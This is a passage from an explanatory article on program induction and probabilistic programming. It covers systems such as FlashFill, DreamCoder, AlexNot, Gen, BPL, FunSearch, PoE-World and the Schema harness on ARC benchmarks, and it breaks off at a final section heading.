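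In the toy language, "sort, then reverse" is the seventh or eighth program to run. A search by number of steps might need 21 tries. But any prior that favors some programs delays others. "Double, drop the first number, double again" has a prior of only 1/8,192, and best-first enumeration tests at least 130 programs before it, whereas a search by number of steps would reach it within the first 85. (Many of the 130 are redundant, since sorting a list twice does the same as sorting it once. Some search methods save time by keeping only one of several programs that give identical outputs on the examples.)

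The probabilities can come from the designer, from counting which operations occurred in earlier solutions, or from a neural network that predicts them for each new task. But a good prior has seldom been enough. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) observe in *DreamCoder* that general-purpose algorithms have almost always been too slow to search even a carefully designed language. Most practical applications have therefore also needed a search algorithm designed for their particular language.

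### FlashFill

FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, is probably the best-known of these applications. Arnania and colleagues call it the canonical success story of learning programs from examples. Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft Research published the method in 2011. If a user types "A.T." next to "Alan Turing", FlashFill looks for a text-editing program that turns the name into those initials and would also turn "Grace Hopper" into "G.H."

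FlashFill works backward from the output to the set of all programs in its language that would produce it, rather than testing programs one at a time. The output "A.T." has ten substrings, counted by position, from single characters up to the whole string. For each substring, FlashFill lists the expressions that yield it. The T could be a fixed letter T, the sixth character of the input, the second capital letter, the last capital letter, or the first letter after a space. The periods have to be fixed text, because the input contains none. Any sequence of these expressions that produces the output from beginning to end is a program, so FlashFill doesn't need to write out each program separately.

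The savings grow quickly with the length of the output. An output of 20 characters has 210 substrings, and if each had ten expressions, a list of 2,100 entries would represent about 6 × 10^20 programs. Computer scientists use the term "version space" for such a compact description of all the programs that fit.

Given a second example, "Grace Hopper" and "G.H.", FlashFill does the same and keeps only what works in both cases. This rules out the fixed letters and "the sixth character", since the H is the seventh. "The second capital letter" and "the last capital letter" both remain, but they give different initials for a name like Ada King Lovelace (A.K. and A.L., respectively). FlashFill then relies on a ranking that favors simpler programs, which acts as a prior. A user who notices the wrong initials can correct them, and the correction becomes a third example.

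The method depends on running operations backward. This is easy for joining pieces of text, because a computer can list every way of splitting a string. It is much harder for adding up a column of numbers, because many different columns have the same total. Microsoft later generalized the method in a framework called PROSE, but the designer of a new language still has to write rules for reversing its operations.

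Almost all the knowledge that keeps FlashFill's search short therefore came from people, who chose the operations, worked out how to reverse them and wrote the ranking. The original FlashFill learned nothing from one spreadsheet that it could use on the next. It works extremely well within its limits, and Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that solvers built only for text, including FlashFill, leave hardly any room for improvement on the latest text problems from competitions.

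### DreamCoder

Ellis and colleagues designed DreamCoder to learn the language and the search strategy, both of which FlashFill's designers had to write. It starts with some general operations and a set of training tasks, typically 100 to 200, then repeats a cycle of three phases.

During the "wake" phase, DreamCoder tries to solve tasks. A neural network uses a task's examples to predict which operations are likely to be useful, and DreamCoder enumerates programs in order of the resulting probabilities. For each task, it keeps up to five solutions with the highest posterior probability.

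In the abstraction phase, it looks for code that several solutions share and turns that code into a new operation if doing so reduces the total length of the library and solutions. For example, a ten-symbol fragment that occurs in six solutions takes up 60 symbols if it is written out each time, but only 16 if it is defined once and then replaced by a one-symbol name. A fragment that occurs in only one solution would grow from 10 symbols to 11, so it stays out of the library.

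The shared code is often hidden. A program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number may look quite different if both use only very basic operations. DreamCoder therefore rewrites solutions in equivalent forms until a common part appears, which here is "apply some function to each item", or what programmers call map. There are about 10^14 ways to rewrite these two programs, but DreamCoder represents them all in a version space with about a million nodes, which it can build in minutes.

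In the dreaming phase, DreamCoder trains the network. Because 200 tasks are too few for that, it writes random programs in its current language, runs them to create new tasks, solves them, and trains the network to predict the solutions. Half of the training data comes from these "dreams" and half from solutions to real tasks.

The toy language can illustrate how a trained network speeds up the search. Suppose that in every example for a task, the output is one number shorter than the input and contains only multiples of 4. A network might then raise the probabilities of doubling and of dropping the first number to 1/4 each, and lower the probability of stopping to 1/4 and those of sorting and reversing to 1/8 each. The program "double, drop the first number, double again" would then be among the first 29 to run, instead of between the 131st and the 208th.

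According to Ellis and colleagues, search time grows roughly as breadth^depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of plausible operations at each step. A larger library reduces the depth but increases the breadth, which the network then reduces. In their main example, sorting, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used that function to find the largest number, and used that in turn to find the nth largest. With this last function, DreamCoder took less than ten minutes to find a sorting program that has only five function calls. Written in the starting operations, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute force would need more than 10^72 years to find it.

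DreamCoder tackled eight kinds of problems.

| Domain | Tasks | What DreamCoder achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers | 218 | Built about 20 new functions and learned to sort |
| Text editing | 128 for training, 108 for testing | Solved 79.6% of the test tasks, up from 3.7% before learning |
| Drawing with a simulated pen | 160 | Solved nearly all of the test tasks |
| Building towers of blocks | 107 | Solved nearly all of the test tasks |
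| Patterns in text, such as prices and dates | 256 | Generated plausible new examples from five given ones |
| Fitting curves | Polynomials and fractions of polynomials | Found formulas without superfluous parameters |
| Physical laws and mathematical identities | 60 | Learned 93% |
| Introductory programming exercises | 20 | Solved all of them, in about five days on 64 processors |

On the text-editing tasks, the average search time also fell, from 235 seconds to 40. The test tasks came from a 2017 competition, where the best program solved 82.4% of them with an hour and eight processors for each problem. With the same time and processors, DreamCoder solved 84.3%. It used one library for all the tasks, while the competition supplied a different hand-made library for each.

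When Ellis and colleagues removed either library learning or the network, the system solved fewer new tasks. The difference was greatest in drawing and tower building, where no reduced version or rival system solved more than 60% of the new tasks.

DreamCoder's searches are short for more reasons than FlashFill's are. It built most of its library from earlier tasks, and its neural network provided much of the guidance. People still chose the tasks, the starting operations, and network designs that suited the data, such as one that is good with images for the drawing tasks. The physics problems came from exam "cheat sheets", and DreamCoder received numerical data that followed each formula, so it never had to work out which quantities to measure. These conditions made Newton's law of gravitation much easier to rediscover than it was to discover originally.

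### Do later tasks reuse the library?

A library helps only if later tasks need the same parts. DreamCoder's tasks came in families with much in common, which may not be true of most collections of real problems. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) studied other researchers' attempts to apply the idea to mathematics, using language models to write the library and the solutions.

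One of these systems, LEGO-Prover, writes formal proofs and stores lemmas (small results that might help with other proofs). It collected more than 20,000 of them. In the published logs, only 1,233 reached the component that writes the final proofs, and exactly one appeared word for word in the solutions to two different problems. Including lemmas that kept their name but changed in content barely raised that count. The other system, TroVE, writes Python functions for word problems. It ended up with 15 functions of its own and reused them successfully three times in 3,201 questions.

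Both systems had nevertheless outperformed versions without a library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected this was because LEGO-Prover retries failed lemmas and TroVE takes a majority vote among 15 attempts. To test this, they prevented reuse and changed as little else as possible. LEGO-Prover solved just one problem fewer, in a small test of 12 problems. TroVE did better without reuse on three of the four subjects tested, and its accuracy on number problems rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), a follow-up study, concludes that LEGO-Prover's lemmas are too specific to be useful elsewhere.

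These results weaken the hope that a library will keep growing more useful as a system moves on to broader problems, which nobody has shown for tasks as diverse as those that language models handle. They don't refute DreamCoder, because it searches in the language it has learned and so can hardly avoid using its library, whereas a language model can write a fresh solution. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also suspect that the word problems are too varied for a library to help much, and that Python's standard libraries already contain the parts they share.

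### AlexNot

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a program inductor that uses no neural networks. AlexNot solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the colored-grid benchmark. These puzzles are hard for a simple search because the benchmark's makers removed every puzzle that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle.

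AlexNot looks for the program that compresses the examples best, which means weighing a program's errors against its complexity. As a made-up example, suppose a 40-bit program reproduces a 10-by-10 grid in ten colors except for three cells. Writing down the grid cell by cell would take about 332 bits. Correcting a cell takes about 10 bits, nearly 7 to say which cell it is and a little over 3 for the color, so the program and its corrections total 70 bits. A flawless program of 90 bits would do worse. But more evidence justifies a more complicated rule. If there are three example grids and the short program gets three cells wrong in each, its total rises to 130 bits, while the flawless program still takes 90.

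Such a score also gives partial credit, which program search usually lacks. A program that gets most of a grid's cells right scores better than one that gets them all wrong. AlexNot can therefore use an evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of candidate programs, alters or combines the better ones, and replaces weaker candidates with the best of the results. Because AlexNot keeps many hypotheses, it produces an approximate posterior over possible answers as well as a single best answer.

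Random changes alone would waste most of the search, so hand-written pattern-matchers guide it. They use what psychologists call core knowledge, concepts that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting, and the difference between same and different. For example, a matcher might detect that each output contains the same shapes as its input in new positions, which would make programs that move shapes a good place to start. DreamCoder instead trains a neural network to guide its search.

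AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 puzzles in the benchmark's public evaluation set, a score of 13.33%. Each puzzle took about 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger compare this with the best results from the 2025 competition, which ARC Prize, the organizer, lists as 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, at $0.20 per puzzle, more than 5,000 times AlexNot's cost. The comparison slightly favors AlexNot, because the competitors were scored on private puzzles, whereas anyone developing a solver can study the public ones. The comparison is also out of date. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a top private score of 91.25% in 2026, and *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes language-model agents that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard by writing and testing programs.

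Still, 13.33% is respectable for a system of this type. Another recent solver, described in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, also uses a language made for these puzzles. It solved 13.5% of the training tasks and 3.5% of the evaluation tasks in the easier first version of the benchmark.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025. The combination scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, compared with NVARC's winning score of 24.0%. The two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, so the gap is only a rough measure of AlexNot's contribution, but it suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC doesn't. AlexNot can attempt all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes on the competition's hardware, which leaves nearly all of the allotted time for NVARC.

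A second version, AlexNot-ODE, looks for differential equations, which describe how fast a quantity changes. Given a few noisy measurements over time, it rediscovered equations from physics, the life sciences and business. DreamCoder's curve-fitting tasks were similar, but their data came from formulas, whereas these equations describe real-world processes. The result shows that the approach can work beyond colored grids, but not that one system can handle any subject, because people have to supply different building blocks for finding equations than for moving shapes around.

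In AlexNot, as in FlashFill, the designers supply the knowledge that keeps the search short. The rules of ARC-AGI draw only on core knowledge, so anyone writing a language for the puzzles knows roughly what it has to contain. Few problems outside a benchmark come with such a list. Nobody knows, for example, which operations a language would need for recognizing a face or translating a poem.

Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept, not a replacement for deep learning. "We do not think our field should return to pure-symbolic AI," they write, meaning AI whose knowledge is all explicit code. They want to add explicit programs to neural systems, partly by having language models convert themselves into hybrids of the two.

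## Probabilistic programming

A probabilistic program makes random choices as it runs, so the same input can produce different outputs. Statisticians and AI researchers use such programs to model how data came about. The output represents the data, and the random choices represent the hidden facts behind the data. Inference works backward from observed data to the hidden facts that probably produced them.

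### A model of an opinion poll

Staton, in *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, gives a short example. In a poll of 100 people, 51 support a candidate and 49 don't. How likely is the candidate to win? The program has three lines, written here in plain English:

voteShare = a random number between 0 and 1

votes = 100 answers, each of which is "yes" with probability voteShare

wins = whether voteShare is above 0.5

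The hidden variable is voteShare, the candidate's support among all voters. The first line is a prior that treats every share as equally likely. The simplest way to take the poll into account, or "condition" on it, is to run the program a million times and discard every run that doesn't produce exactly 51 yes answers. Under this prior, every total from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so about 9,900 runs remain. Their values of voteShare are a sample from the posterior. About 58% of them are above 0.5, so the candidate has about a 58% chance of winning, and 95% of them lie between roughly 0.41 and 0.61.

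Anyone who reads the program can see and change its assumptions. A pollster who rules out landslides could change the first line to "a random number between 0.4 and 0.6", which lowers the estimated chance of winning slightly, to 57%.

This method, called rejection sampling, discards almost every run, and the share it discards grows with the amount of data. With a poll of 10,000 people, only one run in 10,001 would match.

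### Importance sampling

Importance sampling keeps every run and gives it a weight. If the guesses come from the prior, the weight is the probability of the data given the guessed values. In the poll, a run with a voteShare of 0.51 gets about 2,700 times the weight of a run with 0.70. If the guesses come from another source, which may produce better guesses, the weight also corrects for how often that source produces each value.

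Guessing works poorly when there are many hidden variables. Suppose a guess is useful only if every variable falls within the best tenth of its range. With one variable, one guess in ten is useful. With three, it's one in a thousand, and with ten, one in ten billion.

Becker, Huot and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference* while fitting a curve, y = a + bx + cx², to noisy points. Importance sampling worked well with only the three hidden variables a, b and c. But the data included stray measurements unrelated to the curve, so they gave each point a hidden outlier flag with a 10% chance of being true. Twenty flags have about a million possible combinations. The new model described the data better, but several of the resulting curves fitted poorly even with 100,000 guesses, about as many as the graphics processor (GPU) could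 comfortably hold.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts with one complete guess and keeps changing it. The rules for accepting changes ensure that, in the long run, the method visits each possible guess in proportion to its posterior probability. Gibbs sampling, one version of MCMC, picks a hidden variable, calculates the probability of each of its values given the current values of all the other variables, and draws a new value using those probabilities.

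In the curve model, ordinary points have a typical error of 0.05, and outliers can fall anywhere between -2 and 2. A point exactly on the current curve therefore has about a 0.3% chance of being an outlier, while a point 0.2 away has a 91% chance. Becker and colleagues used Gibbs sampling for the outlier flags and another, gradient-based MCMC method for a, b and c. The combination found accurate curves where importance sampling had failed.

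MCMC slows down when hidden variables have to change together. Suppose the data show that two hidden switches are almost certainly in the same position, but not which one. If mismatched positions have a total probability of 0.1%, Gibbs sampling gets from "both on" to "both off" about once in 1,000 updates, because it changes one switch at a time and has to pass through a mismatch. With ten switches that all have to match, the positions in between can be much less probable.

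Having many variables is less of a problem if each depends on only a few others. Becker and colleagues also worked on the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid turns on or off according to the state of its neighbors. They gave the computer a board of about a million cells and had it infer a board that could have come one step earlier. There are more than 10^300,000 possible boards, but distant cells don't affect one another directly, so the computer could update many cells at once. It ran 500 rounds of updates in 2.8 seconds on one GPU. When they ran the inferred board forward one step, it reproduced about 93% of the cells in the given board.

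### Sequential Monte Carlo

When data arrive over time, sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) keeps a collection of guesses, called particles, and updates them with each observation. Becker and colleagues used it to locate a simulated robot that has a map of its surroundings and measures the distance to the walls in eight directions. Each particle is a guess about where the robot has been. At every step, the method extends each particle with a move the robot might have made, weights it by how well it fits the measured distances, then copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones.

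More hidden variables per step make good guesses rarer, as in importance sampling. If only one particle fits the new data, nearly all the survivors will be copies of it and will contain any earlier errors it had. Adding particles helps, but improving the guesses can help more. Becker and colleagues compared a basic version that used 200 particles with one that first tested a grid of nearby positions against the measurements and then guessed around the best one. The second version needed only five particles, was more accurate, and took 2.4 milliseconds instead of more than 50.

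### Church and Gen

Church, a language from 2008, let users write almost any random process as a program and ask questions about it, while a general-purpose algorithm did the inference. This is convenient, but no one algorithm works well for every model. In Gen, a later language from MIT, users can program the inference too. Each run produces a trace, which records the name and value of every random choice. Gen has operations for producing a trace, calculating its probability, and changing some of its values. Users can combine these into their own versions of the methods above, such as the mixture of two MCMC methods for the outlier problem. Becker and colleagues' language, GenJAX, brings this approach to GPUs. In a simple coin-flip test, its inference took only 0.4% longer than code written by hand for the task.

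The curve example shows that inference can produce a wrong posterior even when the model is right. A reader can't tell from the variable names and probabilities whether the inference succeeded, so any safety guarantee based on them would have to cover the inference as well as the model.

### Handwritten characters as programs

Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), published in 2015 by Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum, learns a new handwritten character from a single picture. They tested it on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviews the original results and later work.

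*Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a concept in BPL as a program that generates examples of the concept. The program for a character specifies its strokes, the smaller pen movements that make up each stroke, and how the strokes connect. Running the program again produces a slightly different drawing of the same character. Given a picture, BPL searches for programs that could plausibly have drawn it. It can then recognize another drawing of the character by checking how well one of those programs accounts for the new drawing.

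In the main test, the system sees one picture of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 pictures from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, though they might have done better with more time or a reward for accuracy. BPL was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 13.5% for a simple convolutional network, the standard kind of neural network for images, and 8.0% for the best network then available, even after it was trained on many altered copies of the pictures.

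BPL could also draw new examples of a character it had seen only once. Judges who tried to tell these from people's drawings were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and only three of the 48 judges did reliably better than chance. For characters that BPL invented to match an unfamiliar alphabet, judges were right 49% of the time. BPL was less convincing when it had to reproduce, stroke by stroke, how someone had drawn a character, and judges were right 59% of the time.

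### Neural networks on Omniglot since 2015

Networks improved quickly on Omniglot, partly because researchers made the test easier. Many took the 20 characters from different alphabets, which made the characters easier to tell apart, and added rotated copies of the training characters as new characters. A prototypical network, which is trained on thousands of small one-shot tests, had an error rate of 4.0% on this easier version. When Lake and colleagues retrained it for the original test, its error rate was 13.7%.

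A network eventually beat BPL on the original test without such help. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) presented AttentiveMatcher, which compares the parts of two pictures using the attention mechanism found in language models. Its error rate was 2.5%. It made no errors when each of the 20 pictures to be identified had to have a different answer, so that a confident match for one picture ruled out that answer for the others.

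The table gives error rates on the original test for systems trained without rotated or distorted pictures. For the right-hand column, the systems learned from only five alphabets, which is closer to what most people know.

| | 30 training alphabets | 5 training alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | (not applicable) |
| BPL (2015) | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
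| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| AttentiveMatcher (2021) | 2.5% | 21% |

With five alphabets, BPL was far ahead. Adding rotated copies reduced AttentiveMatcher's error rate to 4.9%, and also assuming that every answer was different reduced it to 1.5%. BPL also had help, since its designers built in the idea that characters consist of strokes and trained it on recordings of people's pen movements as well as finished pictures. Its ability to learn from little data is therefore evidence that it helps to know how the data arose, but it doesn't show that a program inductor could have learned this without being given it.

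More recent networks also do well. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) cites accuracies of 97.6% and 98.7% for two earlier networks choosing among 20 characters, although these scores probably come from the easier test with mixed alphabets. In 2019, Lake and colleagues found that networks varied characters too much or too little when drawing them, and that no new system had tried all five of Omniglot's tasks. Researchers still compare networks with people on one-shot drawing, but not always under the original conditions. For example, *Latent Representation Matters* (2024) trains its networks on all but three characters from every alphabet, so they have already seen every alphabet in the test.

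### Learning the structure of a model

In the poll and curve examples, people wrote the program and the computer inferred only the hidden values. Program induction also requires finding the program, which this field calls structure learning. BPL does this in part, working out which strokes make up a character, but people wrote the general program for drawing characters.

Structure learning is much harder, first because there are so many possible structures. Da Costa (2024), in *Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-ended Learning Agents*, notes that the number of possible explanations grows very rapidly as a model gains variables. Even if a structure specifies only which variables directly influence which others, without loops, there are 25 structures for three variables, 29,281 for five, and about 4 × 10^18 for ten.

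To compare two structures, the learner also has to run a separate inference for each, averaging over all the values its hidden variables might take. In the poll example, one structure treats every answer as a fair coin flip, and another makes answers depend on an unknown voteShare. The first gives a probability of about 7.8% to exactly 51 yes answers. The second spreads its probability evenly over all 101 possible totals, so it gives 51 only about 1%. With equal priors, the coin-flip structure has a posterior of about 89%. If the poll had found 70 yes answers, the second structure would have been favored by more than 400 to 1. The averaging penalizes unnecessary flexibility, but for most models nobody can compute it exactly, so each comparison requires another round of sampling.

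The structures the learner considers must also include the right kind. Da Costa discusses agents that inferred probabilistic programs for the rules of simplified Atari games, and so learned the games about as quickly as people do. These agents searched programs in the same language the games were written in, which gave them an even bigger head start than AlexNot had. Da Costa adds that probabilistic programs aren't always easy to interpret, even when the search succeeds.

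The strongest results come from subjects with a small, well-chosen language. One of them is time series, such as monthly sales. The learner combines formulas for straight trends, repeating cycles and smooth changes into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives probabilities to whole curves. *Time Series Structure Discovery via Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2016) did this in under 70 lines of code. Saad, Patton and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery*, made the search 10 to 100 times faster than earlier methods for the same models. Each particle carries its own formula, which MCMC moves revise as data arrive. On 1,428 economic data sets, their forecasts were more accurate than those of widely used statistical and neural methods. *Incremental Structure Discovery of Classification via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) extends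 the approach to sorting data into classes.

Probabilistic programs can also model tables and tree-shaped data. In *Scaling Bayesian inference for generative models via probabilistic programming*, Loula Guimarães de Campos (2025) develops models of tables that scale to hundreds of millions of rows. In *Stochastic Summaries*, Stanek and Murali (2026) use as few as 10 examples to learn recursive programs that generate trees. They restrict the language so that the size of a tree limits how many random choices could have produced it, which often lets the computer score a program exactly, without sampling. For instance, if a program stops at each node with probability p and otherwise splits in two, a tree with one split and two endpoints has probability (1 - p) × p².

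Stanek and Murali then used the learned programs to generate large amounts of artificial data and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on that data. On average, the transformer fitted the real data better than the programs did, even though the programs had picked up regularities that a network would normally need far more data to learn.

Language models can also shorten the search by proposing structures. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026), a language model suggests equations, and a separate program fits them to the data and averages their predictions, giving more weight to equations that explain the data better. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) uses whole programs written by a language model as the particles in SMC. Such proposals need checking because, according to *RefineStat* (2025), language models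 asked directly for probabilistic programs often write flawed ones.

### The MIT group's claims

ProbComp's *Probabilistic Computation Project* (2026), a statement from the MIT researchers' circle, proposes to scale up probabilistic programs much as AI companies have scaled up neural networks, which it suggests might be "orders-of-magnitude more efficient and controllable". Systems would learn in real time from one or a few unlabeled examples while using tens of watts, and special hardware could run probabilistic programs with 100 to 10,000 times less power. Engineers could test and debug the programs piece by piece, and the programs could report their uncertainty. The statement gives no tasks or benchmarks for these claims, and the hardware figure isn't a comparison with neural networks doing the same job.

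The published work behind these hopes covers particular tasks, including the time-series forecasts, the robot and the tables. MIT EECS's *Machines that see the world more like humans do* describes a system for another task, working out the positions of objects in a scene. The system is more accurate because it uses knowledge of how objects rest on one another.

*GenMatter* (Li, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) tests a vision system that models a moving scene as small patches of matter grouped into larger clusters, each of which moves roughly as a unit. On 140 videos of camouflaged rotating objects, the system identified the object's pixels with an accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for FlowSAM, a neural network. On ordinary videos, it effectively tied with the neural tracker CoTracker3, scoring 0.79 for tracking to CoTracker3's 0.78. Its grouping of moving dots into objects was also close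 to the judgments of 150 people, while FlowSAM's bore almost no relation to them.

This is good evidence that explicit structure can help with vision. When Li and colleagues removed the clusters, the match with people's judgments fell by more than half (from 0.86 to 0.41 or less), which showed how much the clusters contributed. But people wrote the model, and GenMatter only infers its hidden values. It also relies on neural networks to estimate motion and depth and, for ordinary videos, to recognize visual features and outline the objects at the start. Li and colleagues note that the inference code takes up only a few kilobytes and needs no training for the task, but this leaves out what it took to train those networks. The system processed 0.8 frames per second at full resolution and 9.8 when it used only one data point in 128, with no significant loss of accuracy.

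These tasks cover far less than a language model can do, and none shows how much energy the two approaches need for the same job. ProbComp doesn't expect to match a language model's range by inference alone, or without neural networks. It plans for engineers to write some of the probabilistic code, for the system to learn some from data, and for the rest to come from descriptions in ordinary language.

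## Language models that write explicit programs

A language model trained on code can write a plausible 30-line program in seconds, which is far too long to find by enumeration. The program may still be wrong, so researchers run each candidate in an ordinary interpreter and compare its output with the data. The hypothesis they keep is an explicit program, even though a neural network proposed it.

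### The propose-and-test loop

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case. In one text game, the player has to work out which strings of the letters a to d satisfy a hidden rule, and can ask about any string before taking a quiz. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, played by writing its current guess at the rule as code. It first asked about the string "a", which satisfied the rule.

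| Rule in the program | Strings tried next | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in a | b, c, d, ab, ba (all rejected) | "ba" ends in a, so the rule is wrong |
| Starts and ends in a | aa, aba, ac (all accepted) | "ac" ends in c, so the rule is wrong |
| Has more a's than b's | baa (accepted), abba (rejected), cad (accepted) | All three fit |

The model then answered all eight quiz questions correctly.

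Larger systems use the same loop. The network proposes a program, the interpreter runs it on recorded cases, and the network uses any mismatches between the program's output and the recorded results to revise the program. This repeats until no mismatch remains. If the program describes an environment in which an agent acts, the agent can also plan by trying sequences of actions inside the program before taking any of them for real.

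Blind enumeration would have to try nearly everything shorter than the right program, while a language model mostly samples code that makes sense. In a made-up example, the right program has 60 tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%. The probability of sampling the whole program is then 0.9^60, or about one in 560, so a few thousand samples will almost certainly include it. If the same program has 200 characters, blind enumeration faces about 2^1400 strings of that length.

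A language model can also use a mismatch to work out which part of the program to change while keeping the rest.

### FunSearch, WorldCoder and PoE-World

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, used the loop to make discoveries in mathematics. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem. The problem is to find the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, such that no three of the points lie on a line. People wrote a skeleton program that adds points in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that sets the priorities.

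In FunSearch, an evaluator ran each program, discarded those that failed and scored the rest by the size of the set they built. Each new prompt contained two earlier programs, chosen with a preference for short ones that scored well, and the language model wrote the next in the series. FunSearch evolved several populations of programs separately and periodically replaced the worst half of the populations with copies of the best programs. The language model's weights never changed. With around a million samples, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any such set known before.

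Because the result was a program, the mathematicians could read it. They noticed that it compared positions counted from the beginning with positions counted from the end, and they simplified it into an explicit construction. In a related problem, they found a symmetry in the code and used it to extend the search to larger cases. Being able to read the code was useful here, at least for short programs and expert readers.

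In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) used a language model to write a world model in Python. The program has to fit the agent's experience and be optimistic about the reward the agent can achieve, which gives the agent something to try. On grid worlds and planning tasks, WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, points out that WorldCoder needs no language model when it uses the finished program. In most such agents, the language model itself simulates the world.

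One big program becomes difficult to find and revise as the world gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have the language model write hundreds of small programs instead, each covering one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". A program that sets a value becomes a probability distribution with a peak at that value, and one that doesn't apply treats all values as equally likely. The system then multiplies the distributions:

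P(next observation) is proportional to the product over all programs i of P_i(next observation)^(w_i),

where gradient descent fits the weights w_i to the data. Programs with very low weights drop out. For example, suppose the player's speed can be -2, 0 or 2. A program for the left key gives these values probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a program for walls gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If their weights are 1 and 2, the combination gives 11%, 88% and 1%, so the wall mostly wins.

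Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games, after a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames in each. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 100 points by collecting a key. WorldCoder scored nothing, and so did PPO, a standard deep-learning method, even after 20 million steps of practice. In Pong, PoE-World lost by about 12 points on average and WorldCoder lost by 17, while PPO won by 17 after 20 million steps. PoE-World also depended on an object detector that the researchers had to adapt by hand for each game, so it did not have to identify the objects itself.

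### Schema

Schema uses the language model for that job as well. It is a harness, the software that passes observations to a model and gives it tools. The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells and has up to seven possible actions.

The agent writes a program with two parts. One turns the grid into objects with properties, such as a key with a shape and a color, and keeps track of anything no longer visible. The other defines how each action changes those objects. Given the current situation and an action, the program predicts the next observation, including whether the player will complete the level.

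A backtesting tool replays the recorded history through the program. In one game, the program reproduced 138 of 139 recorded transitions. In the remaining one, it predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue because the player had touched a color-changing device. The agent added this effect, and the revised program reproduced all 139.

The agent can then choose a goal and search for a way to reach it. On the same level, a search of 795 distinct game states found a 15-step solution, although four directions of movement allow about a billion sequences of that length. Schema carries out a plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch, it cancels the rest of the plan and returns the unexpected result to the language model.

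ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on efficiency as well as completion. A player who needs twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level gets a quarter of the credit, and later levels count for more. Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI provide for their models. A model can also run code and keep notes in these tools. The scores are averages over the 25 public games.

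| Model | In its coding tool | With Schema | Games completed with Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 22 |

In the benchmark's official basic harness, which has no such tools, the same models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%.

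Zeng and colleagues tested which parts mattered by removing them one at a time and running Opus 4.8 on ten of the longest games. The full system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 62.3% without backtesting, 59.2% without the planning tools, 58.8% when notes in prose replaced the program, and 52.4% without the step-by-step checks.

The program can also preserve what an agent learns. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, GPT-6 Astra figured out how sliding on ice works after about 2,600 actions. Almost 25,000 actions later, after the software had shortened the model's working notes at least 35 times, the model used the same code to plan a 38-step route through an unfamiliar ice maze. All its predictions for the route were correct.

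The 99.2% score is somewhat uncertain. Schema's first announcement, as quoted by the forum commenter westurner, gave a single score of 99% for "Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5", while the paper reports the two models separately. The paper doesn't state a rule for rerunning games that went badly, or give the spread of scores over repeated runs on ARC-AGI-3. The games are also public, so a designer can tune a harness to them. Memorized solutions are less of a concern because, according to the paper, these models' training data ends in January or February 2026, before the games came out in March.

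### How much the code contributes

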